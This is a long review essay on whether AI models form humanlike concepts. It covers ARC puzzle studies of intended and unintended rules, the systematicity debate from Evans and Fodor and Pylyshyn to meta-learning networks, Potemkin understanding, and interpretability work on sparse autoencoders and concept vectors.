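| Example 1 | blue (1) | green (3) | red (2) | green | green |
| Example 2 | red (2) | yellow (4) | blue (1) | yellow | yellow |
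| Test | yellow (4) | blue (1) | red (2) | blue | yellow |

Gemini also got the real test grid wrong. The codes are arbitrary and aren't visible in a picture of the puzzle.

An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right colour on the test grid.

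In the condition with text and Python, the correct grids rested on these kinds of rule:

| | Intended | Unintended | Wrong | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. People's rules more often referred to shapes, lines and other objects, while the models' rules more often referred to cells, rows and values. Even people's unintended rules usually referred to objects, but the models' unintended rules referred to objects less often than their intended ones did.

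The models had much more trouble with some concepts than others. On "clean up" puzzles, where the solver removes stray cells from a pattern, people got 89% right and o3 got 47%, again with text and Python. On counting puzzles, o3 got 80% and people got 61%. Part of the difference is probably clerical, because counting puzzles usually have small answer grids, while clean-up puzzles require the solver to reproduce almost the whole grid. The models used unintended rules most on puzzles about which shape lies at the top or bottom of an overlapping stack. In one of these, Claude identified the bottom shape by finding the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. A partly covered shape does tend to have cells missing, but the rule would fail if another shape in the stack was thin to begin with.

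### Better rules than grids

When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 with Python produced the correct grid in 29.2% of cases but stated the intended rule in 40.0%. The figures were 5.8% and 23.5% for Gemini, and 6.9% and 14.4% for Claude. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, put an object slightly out of place or gave a colour the wrong number. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in about half of o3's answers to the image puzzles and 77% of Gemini's.

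According to Beger and colleagues, studies using Bongard problems and RAVEN suggest that other models that accept images also have more difficulty seeing the pictures than reasoning about them. A model that writes "remove the top and bottom objects" and then draws a grid with one row too few has understood the puzzle, although it scores zero.

### Whether the models lacked the concepts

The unintended rules show that the models lack humanlike concepts only if the models followed the rules they stated and would have used the intended concepts if they had them.

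A model could solve a puzzle in one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues checked for this by comparing each stated rule with the model's output grid. With text input and access to Python, the two matched in 98% of o3's answers, 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. A match doesn't prove that the model used the rule, because several rules can lead to the same grid. A match is stronger evidence when the rule leads to a wrong grid and the model produces exactly that grid. The stated rules are probably a fair guide to what the models did most of the time.

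The other assumption is much weaker. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the cases, and its three rules fell into the same class in only 54% to 56% of them. With Python at medium effort, o3 stated the intended rule in about 57% of cases, but it stated that rule in at least one of its four text conditions in 412 of the 480 cases, or 86%. So in many of the puzzles where o3 sometimes gave another rule, it could find the intended concept but didn't choose it reliably.

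In the terms of Tenenbaum's number game, the models differed from people in their priors. People think a puzzle is much more likely to depend on an object's position than on the rank of its colour code. The models gave the codes more weight than people do, so their priors were less humanlike than the concepts they had.

The difference between o3's 27% and people's 7% is also less clear than it looks. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids, because the person wrote nothing usable. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since only 9% of the rules they could classify were unintended or wrong. But no one recorded people's rules for the grids they got wrong, so their overall record is incomplete. People are known to have stated the intended rule in only 54% of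 all their attempts, compared with 57% for o3.

People might also have used the colour codes if they had seen numbers instead of pictures. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are challenging a common inference, in which researchers gave models ARC puzzles in this same numerical form and concluded from high scores that the models reason with humanlike abstractions. That is a good answer to anyone who relies on the scores alone, but it doesn't show that people and models would differ if they had the same input.

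When o3 produced the right grid from images, its rule was unintended 19.3% of the time, close to the 20.9% for text. This suggests that visible colour codes aren't the whole explanation, but the evidence is limited because o3 could use Python in this condition and may have turned the images into numbers first.

Some unintended rules also contain most of the intended concept. One puzzle in the "inside and outside" group requires the solver to remove magenta shapes that lie outside another shape. Gemini proposed turning a magenta cell black if it touches a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. The researchers classed this as a local substitute for the real concept, but being able to reach the edge without crossing a line is a good definition of "outside", and a mathematician might prefer it. The rule's flaw is that it treats each cell separately instead of treating a shape as one object.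 If a magenta block outside the shape were three cells wide and three high, its middle cell would touch no black cell and would stay magenta.

Sorting the rules therefore takes judgement. Four members of the team independently classified 192 of them, and pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time on average. This agreement is reasonably good but leaves some room for argument about borderline rules like Gemini's.

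Beger and colleagues describe unintended rules as a mismatch with human abstractions rather than as mistakes. They accept that a machine looking for patterns in proteins, for example, may do better without human habits. They think the mismatch matters when a system has to generalise as people expect or explain itself to them. The evidence for a mismatch in behaviour is fairly good, since the models chose the concept a person would choose less consistently than people did. It doesn't show that the models lacked humanlike concepts altogether, because they gave the intended rule with about three-quarters of their correct grids.

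### Later models

All three models date from 2025, and later ones score far higher on ARC. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues gave the newer GPT-5.2 the public ARC puzzles with a symbol in place of each number, so that "?" might stand for blue. Unlike numbers, the symbols have no obvious order and are neither odd nor even. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. It still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but it evidently depended somewhat on the usual numbers, either because it used their arithmetic or because it had seen so many puzzles written that way.

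Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, replaced the human judges with a test that a computer can score. They asked each model to write its rule for a puzzle as a Python program, then ran the program on about 300 more grids that follow the puzzle's intended rule. A rule that fits the original examples only by coincidence should fail on some of these grids. They used 400 existing ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 50 new ones of their own.

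| | Old puzzles: correct grid | Old puzzles: correct program | New puzzles: correct grid | New puzzles: correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 74% | 31% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 79% | 45% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 67% | 64% | 25% |

The models were therefore better at producing a correct grid than at stating a rule that works in general. Programming errors explain little of this gap, because about 85% of the failed programs across all five models in the study ran and returned at least one wrong grid.

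Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a program has to be right hundreds of times and a grid only once. A program that mishandles one rare arrangement fails, even if it uses the right concept. The models also worked at low reasoning effort. There is no proper human comparison either, because the researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one colleague could solve it, but didn't ask people to write programs. Many people who can see that the top object disappears couldn't write a program to remove it.

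The study also looked for answers that contradict a model's own rules. When a model wrote a program that worked on a puzzle's own grids, the researchers compared the program with the model's answers to other questions about the puzzle. They report that the model's wrong answers agreed with the program only 21% of the time on the old puzzles, and conclude that models' answers frequently contradict rules the models have stated correctly. But a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program, so a low figure is unsurprising.

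Even when they had a working program, the three models in the table misjudged 3% to 7% of the old-puzzle grid pairs they had to accept or reject, by the study's counts. They failed 7% to 18% of the time when they had to invent a new example of the rule. On the new puzzles, Claude's failure rates on these two tasks rose to 22% and 42%. The word "frequently" is too strong for the old puzzles but fair for the new ones. A person who understood a rule well enough to program it would presumably make some mistakes too, but it would be surprising if nearly half of their own examples broke the rule.

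*Continual-ARC* (November 2026) includes results for a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. At its highest effort setting, it answered 450 of 464 test grids correctly, with four grids for each of 116 newly written rules. Accidental shortcuts like Gemini's colour sorting can't have been common, because they would usually fail on at least one of the four grids. However, agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote the rules, so they may be the kind of rule the model infers most easily. The score also covers only answers, so an unintended rule that works on every grid would pass.

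Nobody seems to have published a classification of stated rules, like the one for o3, for the strongest models of late 2026. Their high scores make accidental rules less likely, but don't show whether the models choose between equally good rules as a person would.

### Mitchell's position in 2026

In a 2026 essay in The Yale Review, five years after the verdict on humanlike abstractions, Mitchell grants that AI has become very capable, citing gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with long-standing problems in biology. The dispute is now about how models get their answers. Mitchell argues that benchmark accuracy reveals little about this, and that models fail in ways people don't. For example, a word problem about picking kiwis might mention that five of them were smaller than average. This doesn't change the number of kiwis, but models in a 2025 study did substantially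 worse on problems with irrelevant details like this. Mitchell concludes from such errors that if AI systems have internal models of the world at all, "those internal models are not like ours".

The errors alone don't establish this conclusion. They show that models sometimes behave differently from people, but learners with the same internal structure can also behave differently from one another. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out how it models the world.

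Mitchell made a more specific claim in March, in Riley's interview *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026). Mitchell said that dealing with novelty requires models of the world and the ability to make analogies, and "I don't think large language models yet have that kind of capacity". Six months later, GPT-6 Astra built models of unfamiliar games, which is strong evidence against the claim for small, closed worlds, though not against Mitchell's view that AI systems think unlike us.

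Quanta Magazine's podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026) presents Mitchell's view of AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. Mitchell recommends studying it with the methods psychologists use for babies and animals, who also can't reliably explain what they are doing. Psychologists design control experiments to rule out other explanations for a correct answer. For Gemini's puzzle, a control could simply swap two colours. The intended rule would still remove the top and bottom objects, but a rule based on colour codes might remove different ones.

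## Using a concept in many ways and combining it with others

Swapping two colours in a puzzle can reveal which rule a solver followed, but it tests only one use of the rule. People can use a concept in many ways. Someone who understands "inside" can sort pictures by it, draw a new example, correct a drawing that gets it wrong, and understand "a piano inside a whale" on first hearing. The Dartmouth proposal called for concepts that would support inferences and fit into new sentences, so a machine that could use each concept in only one way would fall short of that aim, however well it scored.

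### The generality constraint

The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1982 that someone has a concept only if they can recombine it with others, a requirement philosophers call the generality constraint. As *The generality of particular thought* states it, anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G or H, and that b or c is F. For example, someone who can think that the robin is hungry and that the cat is asleep must also be able to think that the robin is asleep and that the cat is hungry. A creature that could think only "the robin is hungry" would have a single response to hungry robins rather than separate concepts of robins and hunger.

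The Generality Constraint needs limits, since it is unclear whether anyone can really think that Tuesday is hungry. *The generality of particular thought* restricts the constraint to a reasonable range of cases and even then defends only a weaker version than Evans's. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) notes that philosophers disagree considerably about exactly what the constraint should require.

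### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn started from much the same feature of thought, which they called systematicity. Evans had used it to say what a concept is. Fodor and Pylyshyn used it to argue that the mind is not a neural network:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John.
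2. This is not an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, and that each part means the same in both.
4. Nothing about neural networks requires them to build thoughts from reusable parts. A network could represent one of these thoughts and be unable to represent the other.
5. Therefore, neural networks don't explain how people think. A network could run a system of symbols, as a computer chip does, but then the symbols would provide the explanation.

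To support premise 1, they compared speaking a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist can learn the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a native speaker who can say one can say the other. They thought animals were systematic too, and would bet that any animal that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

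Premise 3 also covers inference. It follows from the parts of the phrase "brown cow" that a brown cow is brown and is a cow, as long as "brown" means the same in the phrase as it does in "is brown". Idioms are an exception, because knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help anyone understand that "kicked the bucket" means "died".

Premise 4 is easiest to see in a network that represents a thought as a set of active features. To represent "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", the network might switch on six features: loving, hating, John and Bill as the ones who feel something, and Mary and Sally as the ones they feel it about. But the same six features also fit "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". Adding a separate feature for every combination, such as John-as-lover-of-Mary, would remove the ambiguity, but the network would then need about as many features as there are sentences.

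Systems of symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) defend the argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, but concede that a programmer could add a rule allowing only certain names to come first in a sentence. They reply that a symbol system needs an extra rule to have such gaps, while a network can have them without one. This turns premise 3 into a claim about which explanation is simpler. If some kind of training reliably gave networks reusable parts, that training might explain systematicity equally well.

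*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument as a dilemma. Either networks can't match people on tasks that require new combinations, or they can do so only by implementing a system of symbols. Behavioural tests can settle the first possibility but not the second. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with just four sentences, such as "a loves b" and "b loves a". A speaker who memorised all four would make no mistakes, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows exactly those four. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise stresses that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about mental representations, for which behaviour is only evidence.

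### Instructions in an invented language

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, compared people and a small network on instructions in a made-up language. Each instruction stands for a row of coloured circles. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one, and three other words do something to the circles around them:

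- "fep" repeats the circle before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "blicket" puts the circle before it on both sides of the circle after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

The words can be combined. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green, because "kiki" puts the blue circle for "lug" before the circles for "wif blicket dax". A fourth colour word, "zup", appears only by itself in the examples, so anyone who uses it with "fep" or "kiki" does so for the first time.

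Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then carried out 10 new instructions with the examples still on the screen. The network, which had 1.4 million weights, was first trained on 100,000 languages of this kind. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so it had to infer them from the examples each time. This is meta-learning with fixed weights, the method that later worked for the number game. Lake and Baroni also added typical human mistakes to the training answers, at about the rate people had made them.

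| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when the row was longer than in any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave each word exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the circles in the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The close match in the first row is not very informative, because the training largely ensured it. The network's ability to be almost perfectly systematic is more impressive. The best of the trained networks got every instruction right when it always gave its most probable answer.

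In a separate test, networks learned to turn commands such as "walk twice" into actions, but saw "jump" only by itself. An ordinary network failed on 99% of new commands that contained "jump", while one with the same basic design that was trained by meta-learning failed on 0.2%. Fodor and Pylyshyn were therefore right that ordinary training doesn't guarantee new combinations, but a network can learn to make them without built-in symbols. However, the meta-learning network got every command wrong in a test that required longer sequences of actions than it had been trained on.

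*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar success with pictures of animals. After meta-learning, a network could handle combinations of colour and animal missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when examples of the same kind were grouped together than when they were mixed.

### Failures inside the same language

Lake and Baroni claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and they described one version of their network, trained only on correct answers, as perfectly systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that version on 100 new instructions in the same language, varying which word stood for which colour. It got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

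One instruction the network often got wrong has the form "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". If "zup" is yellow, the answer is yellow, yellow, yellow, red, yellow, red. The network was right in 46% of cases, or 64% when the examples were shuffled. Accepting a second way of grouping the words raises these figures to 70% and 86%. With the examples in their original order, the network was right 62% of the time when "zup" stood for green and 16% when it stood for yellow, although the colour should make no difference. The network had succeeded on the same instruction with "zup" in place of "dax", but the answer to that is six yellow circles, so it could not get the order wrong.

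The network also couldn't learn a version of "fep" that repeated a circle nine times, or one that left it unchanged. All the rules it had practised produced between two and eight circles. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks on rules that never produced exactly four circles. These networks could not reliably learn to repeat a circle four times, even though they had practised with three and five.

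Lake and Baroni had already acknowledged that meta-learning does not extend to kinds of rule a network has not practised, so the trouble with nine circles confirms a known limit. The failures on ordinary instructions are more damaging to their claim. Nobody tested people on the new instructions, and people had made mistakes on almost a fifth of the original ones. Still, it would be strange if people could follow an instruction about green circles but not the same instruction about yellow ones.

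Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current general-purpose networks neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also argues that networks still lack humanlike systematicity. This conclusion is too broad for experiments on such a small network. Their evidence about large language models is a figure from Lake and Baroni's supplementary material, where GPT-4, now several generations old, got 58% of the instructions right.

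Lake and Baroni point out that children are not born with an adult's ability to combine operations, and that this ability seems to change between infancy and preschool. If practice produces it, premise 3 is somewhat weaker, because people would learn to use the reusable parts. But Lake and Baroni accept that children could not learn by practising on 100,000 invented languages.

### Combining changes to a grid

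Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional-ARC*, applied the same method to coloured grids like those in ARC. In one of their invented rule sets, L-shaped objects move down one cell, green objects flip over, and any object that shares the grid with a grey diagonal shape grows upward by one row. A solver sees two examples of each change alone and two of each pair of changes. It must then work out what happens to a green L in a grid with the grey shape, where all three changes apply.

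For comparison, an easier test shows three examples of the full combination. The table gives the share of grids that were entirely correct:

| | Full combination in the examples | Full combination new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| Language model trained on ARC-style puzzles | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same model, trained further on the test's examples | | 78.2% |
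| Small network with meta-learning | 99.9% | 78.3% |

The small network has 5.7 million weights, compared with 8 billion in the specialised language model. It was trained on about 83,000 rule sets in this format, but never on the combinations of three changes in the test. Its average score was 86.7% across four ways of dividing the rule sets between training and test.

o3-mini's score fell sharply, from 64% to 0.5%, and more than 30% of its errors consisted of making just one of the three changes. However, the models had no practice with the format and had to work out for themselves that shape, colour and a neighbouring object each signalled a change. No people took the test, so it is unclear how obvious these signals are. Without examples of the changes in pairs, the small network's average score fell to 21%, so it was much better at extending a combination than at building one from single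 changes.

Later models do far better on ARC-AGI-2, where most puzzles combine several rules. But solvers normally see examples of the rules working together, so these puzzles are more like the easier test. GPT-6 Astra's play in the maze game is better evidence, because the model had to combine what it had learned separately about paths, patrols and combat.

### Potemkin understanding

Using a concept flexibly means using it for different purposes as well as combining it with other concepts. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, then fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked, it says that the word doesn't rhyme.

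Mancoridis and colleagues explain that an exam can cover only a tiny part of what there is to know about a concept, but it works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. They call a set of questions a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly façades with nothing behind them. If models can have this kind of understanding, a high score on an exam written for people doesn't show that a model understands the concept, as it would for a person.

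The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Wrong answers | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 28% | 24% | 33% |
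| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Change something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The paper gives the failure rate for the first task as 0.55, because it doubles the error rate so that 1 stands for guessing.

In another test, the models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged their own work. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5's about 30%, but o3-mini's conflicted only about 1.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 2%. So not all language models contradict themselves often. The low rates for these two reasoning models make sense, because a model that works through a problem before answering can replace a word that doesn't rhyme, as a person would. Despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, as often as any other model.

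The weak point in the argument is its use of a correct definition as the keystone. Potemkin understanding is defined so that no person can have it, but the study did not test whether people who can define a concept correctly might still misunderstand it. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one. Some of the tasks were also hard. The examples for the psychological concepts came from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists decided which posts showed which bias. A person who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with the scientists' judgments.

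Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this problem. They simulated stricter keystones, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly, and found that this only modestly improved its performance on further examples. They also list mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. These mistakes make it likely that some of the failures are unlike a person's, but they don't show how many are.

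### Five uses of one rule

PotARCin, the September 2026 study in which models had to write ARC rules as programs, adapts this approach to rules that a model has only just inferred. Besides writing the program, the models in Beger and colleagues' test had to use each rule in four other ways. If the rule is to keep the largest object and erase the rest, they would have to:

- judge five pairs of grids, and say correctly for all five whether the second grid follows from the first
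- invent a new pair of grids that follows the rule
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid, for instance one with only a green plus sign, to a grid it could have come from.

Each model took every test twice. The table shows how often it gave the ordinary answer to a puzzle and how often it succeeded at all five uses:

| | Old puzzles: ordinary answer | Old puzzles: all five uses | Old puzzles: all five, if successes were independent | New puzzles: ordinary answer | New puzzles: all five uses |
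|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 40% | 45% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 34% | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 20% | 17% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 30% | 64% | 8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 8% | 24% | 1% |

Requiring success on all five tasks lowers anyone's score. If the results were independent, a person who was right 90% of the time on each task would succeed at all five only 59% of the time, about the same as Gemini's score on the old puzzles. The third column of figures shows the result of the same calculation for each model, based on its scores on the separate tasks. All the models did better than those figures, because a puzzle that is easy on one task tends to be easy on the others.

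The separate scores therefore show more clearly what the models could do. On the old puzzles, Gemini's scores ranged from 76% for judging pairs to 88% for working backwards. On the new ones, it scored 50% for working backwards, 42% for inventing pairs, 32% for repairs and 19% for judging pairs, where a program that always answered "no" would have scored 16%. The new puzzles were harder in general, but Claude's results show a real gap between uses. It gave the ordinary answer 64% of the time and worked backwards correctly 71% of the time, but only 25% of its programs were right.

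Beger and colleagues also checked whether testing different uses of a rule reveals more failures than repeating one test. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses. Trying each use once more produced at least one failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for trying a single use five times. Without the task of inventing pairs, the figures were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%. On these puzzles, GPT-5.4 failed mostly because it was unreliable, and much less because it could use a rule in one way but not another. However, the sample was small and excluded every puzzle on which GPT-5.4 had already failed any of the uses.

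The test's design also made inconsistency more likely. Each task began in a new conversation, so the model couldn't see its earlier program and had to infer the rule again from the examples. A person who had worked out a rule would usually remember it. GPT-5.4 succeeded at all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups.

This may explain some of the contradictions between the models' answers and their own working programs. The models' mistakes agreed with those programs only 17% of the time on the new puzzles and 21% on the old ones, but low agreement is expected when the programs are right. A more useful measure is how often a model made a mistake when it had a working program. This rate ranged from 7% to 14% across the five models when they worked backwards on the old puzzles.

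On the new puzzles, the models had the most trouble spotting mistakes that people had made. GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the wrong grids that people produced but none of those that a slightly damaged program produced. People's wrong answers often come from reading the rule differently, and some of those readings may fit the examples as well as the intended one does. A model that accepts such a grid may therefore be following an unintended rule.

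Most of the models were also run at low reasoning effort. In an extra run without time to reason, Claude's score for all five uses on the old puzzles fell from 38% to 22%, so more reasoning than the main test allowed might have raised the scores. The study included none of the stronger models available by late 2026, which may not have the same weaknesses.

### How often people contradict their own definitions

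Neither Mancoridis and colleagues nor Beger and colleagues gave their tasks to ordinary people, so their studies have no human rate to compare with the models'. Both groups assume that someone who can state a rule will usually apply it correctly.

People are sometimes inconsistent, for example about whether a child's car seat is furniture. But that example doesn't show how often they would contradict themselves on tasks like the ones given to the models.

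Lake and Baroni's experiment comes closest to measuring how often people misapply rules they seem to have learned. People's answers counted only if they had first reproduced the examples correctly, and the examples stayed on the screen, yet about 19% of the answers to new instructions were wrong. Nobody asked these people to state the rules, so their mistakes didn't contradict a definition they had given. The seven models in the Potemkin study failed more often, between 28% and 40% of the time depending on the task, but those tasks were different and may have been harder. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to have people define the same concepts or write down the same rules, and then count how often they broke them.

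## How concepts are stored inside neural networks

The 1955 Dartmouth proposal raised the question of how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they would form concepts. In a language model, training does most of the arranging, so researchers have to search the finished network to find out whether it contains a given concept, such as that of a bird.

When a model follows an odd rule on a test, researchers can't tell from its answers whether it lacks the usual concept or just didn't use it. Looking inside the model could help settle this, and researchers can record every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. But as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains, they know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs and still don't understand why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

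### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per concept, but some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers collect the inputs that make it most active and look for something they share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

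Training can favour mixed neurons, which respond to more than one kind of input. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by its own word. If the neuron comes on only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but otherwise has to split its prediction evenly among three words. Its average error, measured by cross-entropy, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two words, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.7. The mixed neuron gives a lower error even if A and B are unrelated.

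Another explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. Each pattern is called a direction because its numbers, one per neuron, can be drawn as an arrow. For example, a network with only two neurons, whose activity can be positive or negative, could use three directions: (1, 0) for "bird", (−0.5, 0.87) for "bridge" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "justice". Reading off a concept means multiplying each neuron's activity by the concept's number for that neuron and adding the results.

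| Concepts present | Activity of the two neurons | Reading for "bird" | Reading for "bridge" | Reading for "justice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bridge | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Bird and bridge | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, a positive reading correctly shows that a concept is present, although two concepts together weaken each other's readings. When all three are present, the readings cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are active at once. This is usually true of text, since most sentences aren't about birds, bridges and justice together. The first neuron, taken alone, responds to all three concepts.

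If concepts are directions, a researcher still has to find out which ones the network uses. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for them:

1. It takes the activity of a layer as input and turns it into a much longer list of numbers, one for each "feature". Most of them should be zero.
2. It rebuilds the original activity by multiplying each feature's number by that feature's direction and adding up the results.
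3. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt activity and the original, plus a penalty that grows with the feature numbers. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to explain each input with only a few features.

Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activity, and extracted between 512 and 131,072 features. They argue that the typical feature is much easier to interpret than a neuron. They left open whether the network really consists of such features or the features are only a convenient description of it.

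### Changing a pattern to see what it does

Finding a pattern in a network that correlates with a concept is fairly weak evidence that the network uses the pattern. A network has so many numbers that some will correlate with almost anything by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of spots tested. The paper reports that common methods for studying networks, including sparse autoencoders, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

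A pattern inside a network may carry information that the network never uses. For example, a pattern might reflect an author's nationality just because nationality correlates with spelling. Researchers can test whether the network uses a pattern by intervening, which means removing, adding or replacing the pattern while the network runs and checking whether its answer changes as expected. Interventions can mislead, according to Méloux and colleagues, so they also need controls.

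One such experiment concerns the concept of an antonym. A language model given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" will usually continue with "late". It relies on attention heads, parts of the network that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Researchers can add up the outputs of the heads that most affect the answer to get a list of numbers called a function vector. If this vector represents the concept itself, it should be much the same when the examples are in French or the question is multiple-choice.

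*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it isn't. The researchers used 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, with five examples in each prompt. For open-ended questions, the vectors grouped by concept in both languages. For multiple-choice questions, they formed a single group, so the vectors for antonyms and categories were similar. The researchers then searched for attention heads whose activity depended on the concept and not on the format, and combined their activity into "concept vectors".

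*Causality ≠ Invariance*, a later study, compared what the two kinds of vector do. The experiment in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) went as follows:

1. Collect a function vector and a concept vector for "antonym" from open-ended questions in English, and further pairs from open-ended questions in French and from multiple-choice questions in English.
2. Add one of these vectors to the model's activity while it answers an open-ended question in English.
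3. Measure how the probabilities of possible next words change, and compare the effects of vectors from different formats.

Function vectors from French prompts made the larger models more likely to answer an English question with a French antonym. Those from multiple-choice prompts made an opening bracket more likely, as if the model were about to write "(a)". Concept vectors barely raised the probability of the French word, and their effects varied less with the format they came from. The patterns that most affect an answer therefore mix the concept with details of how the question is asked, but the models also contain a representation that is less tied to those details, and adding it changes their output. This representation comes close to abstraction in the ordinary sense, since it keeps what the French, English and multiple-choice questions share.

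The 2025 study found stable representations for "antonym" and other verbal concepts but not for "previous" and "next". This fits the results on letter puzzles, where models that knew the alphabet often failed to recognise succession in an unfamiliar alphabet. The 2025 finding is limited because the study looked for a single direction, and a network could represent "next" consistently in a more complicated form.

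### Heads that work with variables

Unlike antonyms, some rules don't depend on what words mean. Anyone who sees "dog cat dog" and then "pen cup" can guess that "pen" comes next, without knowing anything about pens, because the rule is ABA, where A and B can be anything. A network that could follow such rules would be doing something close to algebra.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, handles rules of this sort. They identified three stages, each carried out by a different kind of attention head:

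1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" replace words with variables, using only the relations between the words. The third word of "dog cat dog" becomes A because it repeats the first.
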